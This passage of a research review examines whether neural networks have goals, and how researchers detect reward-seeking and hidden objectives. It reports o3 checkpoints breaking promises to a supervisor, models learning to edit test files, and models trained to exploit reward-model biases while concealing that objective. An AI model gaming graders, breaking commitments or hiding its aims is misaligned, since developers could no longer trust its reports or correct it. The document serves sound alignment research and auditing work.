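Goals may also depend partly on a system's surroundings. An astronaut who sets out for the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, even if she doesn't know they are the same. This is a problem for a purely internal definition of goals, but a property can depend on the surroundings and still be objective, as a stone's weight depends on which planet it is on.

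The remaining reason concerns agents that affect one another. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think. The models they consider either leave out this mutual influence or become impractical because the computation grows exponentially. They admit that a failure to measure something doesn't show that it is absent. It also doesn't show that the thing isn't objective, since a chess position can have a definite best move that nobody can calculate.

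These arguments make a good case that a measurement of goal-directedness always depends on choices and that researchers should state those choices, but they don't show that all choices are equally good. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings, but they would rather put AI agents in realistic simulations and observe how their behavior develops, without attributing goals to them. They acknowledge that simulations may not match how people will use AI in the future.

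### Reading goals from raw weights

Rajcic and Søgaard support their case with their experiment on up to 1,000 small networks, in which neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers could tell from the raw weights which of two tasks a network had learned. Each task was to separate two clusters of points, and the clusters' centers and spreads differed between the tasks. A straight boundary could always separate the clusters, so every network could learn its task. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, though they mention that the type of classifier could explain the failure.

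There is good reason to suspect the classifiers. For example, a network with one hidden neuron might multiply its input by w and then by v. Suppose one task requires vw = 1 and the other vw = −1. The weights (w, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) perform the first task, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) perform the second. No straight line separates the first pair of points from the second, so a linear classifier fails, even though the weights determine the task completely and running the network once on the input 1 reveals it.

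Larger networks make this worse because the order of their hidden neurons is arbitrary. Ten neurons in a layer can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, all of which compute the same function if the connections move with the neurons. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of dealing with this, using networks that had each learned to reproduce one image of a handwritten digit. Simple statistics of the weights identified the digit 40% of the time. A method that accounts for the arbitrary order reached 92%, and running each network on 128 specially chosen inputs reached 98%.

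Even without such methods, the choice of classifier can determine whether we detect what a network has learned. Kurtenbach and Shamir (2025), in *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research*, trained 10,000 small networks, each to recognize one of ten kinds of object, such as churches or parachutes. From the raw weights, a simple statistical method called naive Bayes identified the right kind for 72% of networks. A deep neural network was right for 19%. Logistic regression was right for 10%, the same as chance, so someone who had tried only that method would have found no trace of what the networks had learned.

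So the failure that Rajcic and Søgaard report doesn't show that the information is missing. It has even less bearing on methods that read activations within a single network. In one network the neurons keep the same order, so a researcher can find the ones that track the cheese and change them, as Mini and colleagues did.

Activations can in fact reveal as much as weights do. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, consider networks whose neurons apply a smooth, invertible function to a weighted sum of their inputs. If we record the activations in every layer, we can undo that function and solve linear equations for the weights. The number of test inputs needs only to exceed the width of the widest layer. For a network with ten inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs, 11 inputs are almost always enough. With only the final outputs to go on, their general guarantee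 requires 441. (These guarantees don't carry over to ReLU, a very common function that isn't smooth.)

However, developers have their networks' weights and still don't know what goals those networks have. The classification experiments also identify the task a network was trained on, which can differ from the goal that drives its behavior. For example, all the original CoinRun agents trained on the same task, and the question was whether they had learned to pursue the coin or something that coincided with it.

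### What would count against each view

Goal reductionists expect that a network trained as a whole will have no separate place for goals. If researchers could replace a compact internal state and the network then competently pursued a different outcome, using methods suited to its new circumstances, that should count as evidence against their view.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found something close to this. They studied a 32-billion-parameter language model, Qwen-2.5-Coder, as it wrote programs from lists of two to four steps, such as checking whether any words in a list are palindromes. Just before each step, the combined output of 122 attention heads indicated which step came next. When they copied this output into a program in another language, the model used different code to carry out at least part of the same step 96% of the time.

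This looks a lot like a goal slot, but the prompt had filled it, so the experiment doesn't show that training gives a network a lasting goal of its own. The model also performed almost as well when Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped the 122 heads from reading the task. Performance dropped sharply only when they did the same to a larger set of 250 heads.

The evidence also suggests that the model repeatedly rereads the instructions, compares them with the code so far and works out what remains, rather than holding one state throughout the task. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that this counts as having a goal on some philosophical accounts, including Fodor's, but not on those that require a single state to last throughout the action. Models of this size don't reliably persist when they meet unexpected obstacles.

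A similar result for a goal that appears nowhere in the prompt would be much harder for reductionists to explain, especially if the network pursued it in ways it had never used in training. Belrose and Pope expect to predict an AI's goals from the behaviors in its training data, so a network that consistently pursued an outcome those behaviors didn't illustrate would also be evidence against their view.

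Goal realism would be less plausible if tools that reliably find deliberately planted goals found none in ordinary networks, or if changing a supposed goal variable altered a few familiar routines but never redirected the network in a new situation. Belrose and Pope call goal realism unfalsifiable, but, as a commenter pointed out, that would be true only if nobody could ever build tools good enough to check.

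Rajcic and Søgaard's position would be weaker if researchers who started from different definitions of goals and agents kept identifying the same goal in the same network and correctly predicted its behavior in new situations. It would then be hard to maintain that each researcher had measured only the fit of their own model. The position would be stronger if equally careful researchers reached conflicting conclusions that no further experiment could settle.

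## Whether goals that look alike in training can be told apart from outside

People could watch a network indefinitely and still disagree about its goal. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's goal from its behavior, have worked out mathematically when this happens. Their answers depend heavily on what the observer may assume about the agent's skill and beliefs.

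### Many goals fit one policy

Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that many different reward functions can make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, a reward function that gives every outcome 0 makes every policy optimal, because all policies get the same reward.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes Amin and Singh's 2016 distinction between two kinds of this ambiguity. One is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. The other arises because the agent has acted in only some environments, such as CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. If the agent acts optimally, an experimenter can remove this second kind by watching it in a wide enough range of environments.

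For example, suppose an agent cares about reaching a coin and reaching a wall. We can set the value of the coin at 1 and the value of reaching neither at 0. The experimenter offers two paths, one that always leads to the wall and one that leads to the coin with probability p and otherwise to nothing. The gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. If the agent switches from the wall to the gamble when p rises above 0.3, the wall must be worth 0.3 to it. With enough such choices, the experimenter could recover the whole reward function, up to the harmless constant and multiplier.

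This works only if the agent makes the best choice in every environment, however strange, and a network with fixed weights often won't. If it takes the path to the wall, its goal may be to reach the wall, or its goal may be to get the coin and it misjudged the gamble.

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer about an agent's goal without knowing how well the agent plans. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward function is. For example, a CoinRun agent's reward function could reward coins, monsters or nothing, and the agent would still run right if its planner always produced that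 behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the usual scientific preference for the simplest theory that fits doesn't rule out silly explanations of an agent's behavior. Each explanation pairs a reward function with a planner, which turns the reward into the agent's policy, π. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any pair that fits contains enough information to produce π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. But anyone who has π can build a silly pair from it with very little extra code. One such pair combines a planner that always follows π with a reward of 0 everywhere. Another combines a reward for doing whatever π does with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. These pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. A sensible account of a person, with recognizable goals and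 biases, is likely to be more complicated.

Ruling out the absurd pairs of planner and reward wouldn't be enough to identify the goal either. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), and describing it takes only two extra minus signs. A chess grandmaster may win because she wants to win and plays well, or because she wants to lose and always picks the move that serves that aim worst. The same ambiguity affects MacDermott and colleagues' measure when a mouse runs away from cheese. The negative β could mean that the mouse is avoiding cheese or that it loves cheese and plans terribly, and choosing between these readings requires an assumption about the mouse's planner.

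A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. This loophole is little help to an observer, who would need to know the right answer to design a language that favors it.

How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to do. Armstrong and Mindermann considered an AI system that infers what a human wants and then acts on it. If the system assumes nothing about how the human plans, any policy it follows could fall short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. The problem is smaller for a developer who only wants to predict what a network will do. Both descriptions of the grandmaster predict the same move in every position, so confusing them does no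 harm as long as she stays the same. But if further practice fixed her planning and left her goal alone, the grandmaster who wanted to lose would start losing.

Developers have a more immediate problem because they have seen the network act in only some situations, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the policy perfectly. To predict from a goal how the network will act in other situations, developers must also assume something about how well it plans. Langosco and colleagues, for example, concluded that their agent had kept its skills but was pursuing the wrong goal, because it still got past obstacles. That conclusion is reasonable, but the agent's behavior alone doesn't prove it.

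### One goal and two sets of beliefs

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal, and knows that the agent pursues it perfectly, may be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with a medical AI system that chooses between treatments A and B, aiming to make as many patients as possible recover. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment leads to recovery among its training patients, and how blood pressure correlates with recovery. Developers now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

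Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, which the system can't tell apart. The table shows two models of the world that the system might have learned.

| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | Recovery in training (A / B) | With the drug, world model 1 (A / B) | With the drug, world model 2 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | poor | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
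| 3 | poor | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | good | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | poor | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share recovering | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

The two world models make the same predictions about everything that happened in training, where B was the better treatment. For patients on the drug, a system with world model 1 will choose B and a system with world model 2 will choose A. We can't tell from the system's training behavior which model it has, because the models differ only in what they predict would happen to patients of types 2, 3 and 5 if their blood pressure were good, and these patients never had good blood pressure in training.

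The training data limit how strongly the system can prefer either treatment. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients, and their blood pressure was already good, so the drug changes nothing for them. All of them recover with B and half recover with A, which gives B an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Nothing is known about the other 60%. At worst for B, they would all recover with A and none with B, and at best the reverse. The system's estimate of B's advantage must therefore lie between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Since this range includes negative and positive numbers, an observer can't rule out a preference for either treatment.

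With different training data, an observer could tell which decision the system would make. If 80% of the training patients had had good blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, B's known advantage would be 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the unknown part could change it by at most 0.2 in either direction, so the system would have to choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for when an observer can exclude at least one decision. The condition is easier to meet when the new situation resembles one that was common in training.

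So if the system started choosing A for patients on the drug, a developer might suspect that it had never aimed at recovery, when it had only learned world model 2. In principle, the CoinRun agent might likewise have wanted coins and believed they were always at the end of the level. Bellot and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from behavior alone whether a system believes its decisions are harmful or unfair. All of this assumes that agents choose optimally given their beliefs. Dropping that assumption lets more explanations fit the behavior, so it can't make prediction easier.

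An experimenter who can change a system's beliefs can avoid this problem, because they no longer have to guess those beliefs from its actions.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Reward-seeking is hard to detect from outside because it shows in a model's behavior only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. Models sometimes write about graders in their reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't reveal every case. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two checkpoints from o3's training discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In other models, some signs of grader awareness appear only in the activations. Højmark and colleagues therefore define reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Like Ward and colleagues'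 definition of intention, this definition is based on what would change if something else were true.

Højmark and colleagues avoided stating new facts in the prompt, the easiest way to change a model's beliefs, because the model may not believe an odd claim or may treat it as a test. In one transcript they picked out, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A test for reward-seeking would miss a model that reasons this way.

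Instead, they trained the beliefs into the model. They first described a world in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader prefers double quotes. A language model then turned this description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, totaling about 10 million tokens. The documents describe the grader's preferences but never show a model acting on them, because a model trained on such scenes might simply imitate them.

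Most of the beliefs concerned three choices of coding style: whether to build a list with a comprehension (a single expression) or a loop, whether to use single or double quotes, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop. None of these choices has a correct answer, and any competent model can write code either way. This removes much of the doubt about planning that Armstrong and Mindermann raise, because a model's use of single quotes isn't a failed attempt to use double quotes.

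Changing a single belief wasn't enough to tell the goals apart. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then used documents to teach it that EU law requires comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law and began writing comprehensions. Such models changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell from the size of the change whom the models were trying to please. Similarly, a model that learns what its grader likes may infer that users like it too, and then do it for the users.

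A simplified equation shows the problem. Suppose the log-odds that a model writes a comprehension are

b + g × G + u × U.

Here G is +1 if the model believes the grader prefers comprehensions and −1 if it believes the grader prefers loops, and U is the same for users. g and u measure how strongly each preference influences the model, and b is the model's own habit. If the model assumes that users agree with the grader, then changing G from −1 to +1 also changes U, and the log-odds change by 2(g + u). A large change could come from a model influenced only by the grader's preference or from one influenced only by users' preferences.

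The solution is to set the two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the opposite. In the equation, the difference between the copies is (b + g − u) − (b − g + u) = 2(g − u). This is positive only if the grader has more influence than users, and the model's own habit cancels out. Højmark and colleagues' actual measure is

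gap = logit R(grader wants f, other authority doesn't) − logit R(other authority wants f, grader doesn't),

where R is the share of answers with the feature f, and logit R = log(R / (1 − R)).

They use log-odds because a percentage near 0 or 100 can move only slightly closer to that limit, even when the odds change a lot. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 50% to 67%, but it adds only one percentage point. They also calculate each rate as if there were one extra answer with the feature and one without it, so that rates of exactly 0% or 100% don't produce infinite values.

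The gap measures only a difference in influence, so it is zero both when graders and users influence the model equally and when neither influences it at all. Comparing more authorities helps only if one of them has little influence, since it can then serve as a reference point. Højmark and colleagues included fictional EU coding regulations for this purpose, alongside the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. An authority they didn't test might still influence the model more than any of these.

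### Checking the method on planted targets

To check the method against known answers, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they put the model in a workspace full of documents with conflicting preferences and told it whose side to take. They kept only the runs in which it took that side, had the model rewrite its reasoning as though pleasing that authority were its own aim, and trained on the result.

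On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three versions. For example, when the grader-pleasing version learned that the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the two copies' rates of writing them differed by 81 percentage points in the grader's favor. The method also identified the right authority for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership on three other sets of coding tasks.

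The user-pleasing version did not, as its average gap on those three sets of tasks slightly favored the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to how that version was trained rather than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, their separate checks showed that the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well, and the error had shrunk during development as they added more varied training data. The user-pleasing version had also moved toward users compared with the original model.

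These explanations are plausible, but Højmark and colleagues already knew the model's target when they offered them. A researcher who knew nothing about its training would have concluded from most of the tasks that it favored the grader. This failure suggests that how the gap changes from one related model to another is more reliable evidence than the sign of the gap in a single model. The successes are also limited evidence, because Højmark and colleagues used fairly little data to train the targets into the models and think this training may have taught surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

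### Results on o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two opposite sets of beliefs, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all the tasks, the gaps between the grader and every other authority grew during training. The gaps among the other authorities stayed small. The growth was clear on the short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and sometimes absent on tasks that involved an ethical dilemma or longer programming exercises.

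Højmark and colleagues separately checked several explanations for the growth, like later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, or reasoning for longer and so recalling them more often. They found that none adequately accounted for it. The small gaps between other authorities don't by themselves rule out such explanations, because amplifying a gap near zero still leaves it near zero.

Højmark and colleagues used the same method to test the late checkpoint's honesty, and they ran the test on an early checkpoint too. In the task about promises, the model can finish its coding only with a certain editing tool. The tool requires administrator rights, and to get them the model has to promise a supervisor never to use the tool.

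| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Early in training, the model's odds of breaking its promise roughly doubled if it believed that the grader rewards finishing. Late in training, the same belief multiplied them by about 68. The difference was also small early and large late in a task that pushed the model to falsify regulatory reports.

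The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing (87%), so learning this did not make it less honest. The rate fell to 9% when it instead learned that the grader rewards honesty. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they discuss honesty and promises so much.

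Documents can also change behavior without changing what a model believes about its grader. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that only discuss a model's tendency to cheat for reward can make it cheat more or less. This objection applies more to the honesty documents than to the ones about quotation marks, because the honesty documents describe graders that reward agents for secretly breaking rules. But the same kind of documents changed the early checkpoint's behavior much less, so any direct effect of the text would also have to have grown during training.

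### Results on models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, provided models for a different kind of check. It had used reinforcement learning to train two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem, a form of reward hacking, which means getting reward in ways the developers didn't intend. A model could learn this as a narrow trick without learning to satisfy graders in general. If it had become a broader reward-seeker, it should also use loops or comprehensions depending on which the grader rewards, even though that choice has nothing to do with test files.

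The average difference in the grader's favor rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the reward hacker for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. These figures are for comprehensions on the short Python problems, averaged over the grader's conflicts with the three other authorities. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly, which fits its larger rise.

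The result for gpt-oss-120b is strong evidence that learning to cheat on tests made the model more responsive to graders in general, since the documents never mentioned the cheating methods it had learned. The evidence from Kimi K2.5 is weaker. When the grader's preference conflicted with users', its difference rose only from 0 to 7 points. Højmark and colleagues trained one copy for each setting. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates varied by 4 to 6 points, even though the repetitions shared most of their documents. The documents were also about OpenAI, whose leadership has little relevance to Kimi K2.5.

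### Why training might favor reward-seeking

A rule such as "edit the test file" earns reward only in environments with test files, whereas working out what the grader wants can earn reward in almost all environments. As training becomes more varied, it can therefore keep strengthening the general strategy, while each narrow rule gets a smaller share of the practice. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing power will favor strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki,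 Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that training can also strengthen a trait that is correlated with reward but doesn't cause it, and describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose 10% of a model's answers mention the grader, and these succeed 80% of the time while the others succeed 60% of the time. If training reweighted answers in proportion to their success, the share that mention the grader would rise to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.54), or about 13%, in one round.

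### What the gap leaves open

The growth in o3's reward-seeking was observed in a single training run and may not be typical. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, or the setup may not have suited it. Højmark and colleagues warn that the second explanation is possible whenever a new model shows no reward-seeking, and they had to revise their own documents and training many times to get reliable results.

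Most of the tasks were short and simple, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A model might follow the grader when it writes code but ignore graders in ordinary conversation. Models recalled the documents less reliably in longer, more complicated tasks, so a small gap there is hard to interpret. Schoen, who worked on the study, adds that the tested models almost certainly were not trained to work alongside other AI agents, unlike newer models, which presumably were.

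The test also cannot show why a model wants the grader's approval. The model might want approval for its own sake, or it might want something else and seek approval so that its developers don't retrain it. Both models would do whatever they believed the grader rewards, so both would have a large gap. They would behave differently once the grader could no longer affect anything they cared about, because the model that sought approval only to avoid retraining would have no reason to keep seeking it.

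Some people who saw the late o3 checkpoint's reasoning said the model was "just" seeking reward in the current training episode, and was therefore less worrying. One of the researchers who had examined that reasoning replied, in a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, that "we can't tell what it is". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of related motivations with blurry boundaries between them, and gives reward-seeking no special status among them.

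An experimenter could try to separate ends from means here as with Kenton and colleagues' mouse, by breaking the link between them. They would teach one copy of a model that the grader's scores still determine how its developers retrain it, and another copy that the scores no longer have any consequences. If the second copy stopped pursuing what the grader prefers, the model had probably been pursuing approval as a means to something else. This would be harder than teaching a preference for double quotes, since the model would have to believe something quite unusual about its situation. Højmark and colleagues worry that more capable models will notice when someone has altered their beliefs and hide the behavior that would reveal their goals.

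## Whether a goal found inside a network is what moves it

A model that hides its goal from experimenters still has to compute its actions, so researchers have also looked for goals inside networks. The mechanistic tests described earlier run from weak to strong. Researchers first decode a variable, then change it to see whether behavior changes, then erase it to see whether the network needs it. In the two strongest tests, they write in a new value to see whether the network competently pursues a different outcome, and then repeat all this in new situations. In most experiments so far, the variable has passed only the first one or two tests.

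### A map that researchers could read but not move

In their grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves lay on a shortest path, and on the largest, 78.7% did. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

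A wrong move could mean that the model wasn't trying to reach the goal, or that it was trying but had a wrong representation of the grid. To find out which, Arghal and colleagues used probes to decode that representation from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. Across the grid sizes, the better probes labeled about 70% of squares correctly. They usually marked the right square as the goal, along with some of its neighbors, and they often missed walls. Even on the largest grids, their best estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were less than two steps off on average.

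Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid. They conclude that many of the model's errors come from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible, but the decoded map describes the model's moves less well than the real grid does. On 7 by 7 grids, 9.9% of moves were wrong judged by the decoded map, and 86.6% of those were right on the real grid. So about 8.6% of all moves were right only on the real grid, while a similar calculation gives 1.3% that were right only on the decoded map. On 15 by 15 grids, both shares were about 13%. At least on small grids, the model must be acting on better information than the probes recovered.

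The patching results also give little reason to think the model acts on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the model or the goal, so that no move was best in both. They copied activations from one run into the other at layer 7, 15 or 23. In 456 runs, the model's move never changed, even when they patched the activations for the text of the grid.

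Patching every layer at once did change the move. But patching them all at the text of the grid is much like giving the model the other grid to read, and patching them just before the answer may only copy a decision the model has already made.

The decoded map has therefore passed the first test but not the second. That doesn't prove the model ignores it. Arghal and colleagues think the information is spread across layers, in which case the unpatched layers could supply the old position. Alternatively, the model may look back at the grid while it reasons and never use the summary at the end of the prompt.

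Even a successful patch would have shown only that the model follows instructions, since the prompt specified which square to reach. Another experiment revealed an attraction to keys that was not part of the instructions. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. In grids with two equally short paths, the model took the path with a useless key 67.3% of the time.

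The researchers suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their probes could not have revealed an attraction to keys, because the researchers had trained them to recognize only the model, the goal, walls and open squares. A probe detects only what it is trained to detect, so something else may attract the model even when the decoded map shows the goal in the right place.

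### Why reading is not enough

A simplified CoinRun agent shows how a probe with a perfect score can mislead. Suppose one of the agent's activations equals w, the column of the wall at the end of the level, and the agent moves right until it reaches the wall. In training, the coin is always in column w − 1. A researcher who trains a probe to find the coin on these levels gets a perfect score even though the agent doesn't represent the coin, because the probe can subtract 1 from w.

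Researchers can catch this mistake by testing the probe on levels where the coin is somewhere else. That test doesn't help if the agent also has an activation for the coin's column but never uses it, like the robot that stored the door's location but followed the wall. So a probe trained on ordinary data, like an observer of behavior, can confuse two things that always occur together. The network may also not use the information that the probe reads.

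Language models make the second problem worse because they represent many objectives. A model that has read about graders, users and governments can represent what each of them wants without pursuing it, just as a chess player considers an opponent's plans in order to stop them. A represented objective drives the network's behavior only if the network chooses its actions to achieve it, and a probe doesn't measure whether it does.

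### Writing a route into a Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) went further than decoding in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate part for predicting the effects of its actions.

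Each of the network's three main layers has the same 8 by 8 layout as the board, with 32 activations for each square. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the player would later step onto a given square, and from which direction, and whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square, so it had little opportunity to compute a route itself. Probes given the raw board instead did far worse.

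The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first drafted a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the short one was blocked. When Bush and colleagues forced the player to stand still for five steps, the arrows came to match its later moves better, as one would expect if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

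To test whether the network used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. For each direction, and for "never", a probe has a list of 32 weights, w, which it uses to recognize that answer. Bush and colleagues changed the activations g for a square to

g′ = g + w.

The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for one direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of about the same size.

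| Layer changed | Player takes long route: probe weights | Player takes long route: random weights | Box takes long route: probe weights | Box takes long route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, and their success varied a lot from one set to another. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance on the short route are enough to stop the network from taking it. But the probe weights worked much better in every layer, and the decoded plans changed along with the moves.

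These plans pass the first two tests and much of the fourth. In levels the network had not seen before, Bush and colleagues added only one arrow and some blocked squares to its plan, and the network filled in the rest of the route and finished the level. The interventions redirected the plan instead of removing it, so they don't show whether the network could finish a level without a plan.

### Whether a plan is a goal

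A plan is a series of steps, and a goal is the outcome those steps are meant to bring about. In the Sokoban experiment, Bush and colleagues made the network take a longer route, but it still put the boxes on the targets. They had changed its plan but not the outcome, so they didn't locate its goal.

Their results do make it more likely that the network contains a goal. They count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. Evaluating a plan requires a standard, and in this network, plans that connect boxes to targets seem to meet it. But their evidence for evaluation consists of examples of the network revising a plan. A goal reductionist could say that the network has learned rules for extending and correcting routes, such as "continue the arrow toward the nearest free target", with no separate representation of a solved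 puzzle.

A more direct test would be to find the activations that mark a square as a target, use them to mark an ordinary square, and see whether the network plans how to push a box there. This test could still miss a proxy, such as the color of the doors in the earlier maze example, so researchers would also have to examine the network's plans in levels where the targets and the suspected proxy are in different places.

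Plans are still useful evidence about goals. Researchers can see where a plan leads before the network carries it out, which would be valuable if the plan were dangerous.

### Searching for an objective that someone had planted

In the Sokoban study, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Marks and colleagues tested the harder case in 2025 by training a language model to have a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model.

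The planted objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training method and repeat it on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that put chocolate in recipes, use unnecessary decimal places or encourage people to vote. They then rewarded it for exploiting 46 of these biases. One of the others was giving lower scores to answers that admit to such flaws, and they used this bias to train the model to keep its objective secret.

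The reward training did not include the remaining five biases, but the model learned to exploit them too, although it had only read about them. This is good evidence that the model had learned something more general than 46 separate habits. How well it generalized depended on the training method, since a version that only imitated high-scoring answers did worse.

After being trained to keep its objective secret, the replica almost never admitted it. Marks and colleagues had got their original model to reveal its biases in 1.2% of samples by having it write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% by having it continue a text about an assistant's strange behavior. Both methods almost always failed on the replica.

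Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the replica with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. One feature was active when the model added a needless decimal place, recommended a movie or told a user to vote, and when it read the documents about biased reward models. We would hope to find a shared feature like this if such different behaviors served a common objective.

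However, the same feature is active on chemistry and other technical text in the original model, so its meaning is unclear. The evidence is also correlational, so it passes only the first test. A better test would be to suppress the feature and see whether the model stops exploiting all the biases at once, including the five it was never rewarded for exploiting. If it stopped adding decimals but kept recommending movies, the feature would be only part of the mechanism.

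### What later audits found

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents. A single agent found the objective in Marks and colleagues' model 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the objective. Anthropic also used this model to develop the agents, so the rates may be too high.

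AuditBench lets researchers repeat such tests on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess it. An AI investigator made ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write many openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some easier-to-audit models but made the investigator slightly worse on the models trained most strongly to keep their behavior secret.

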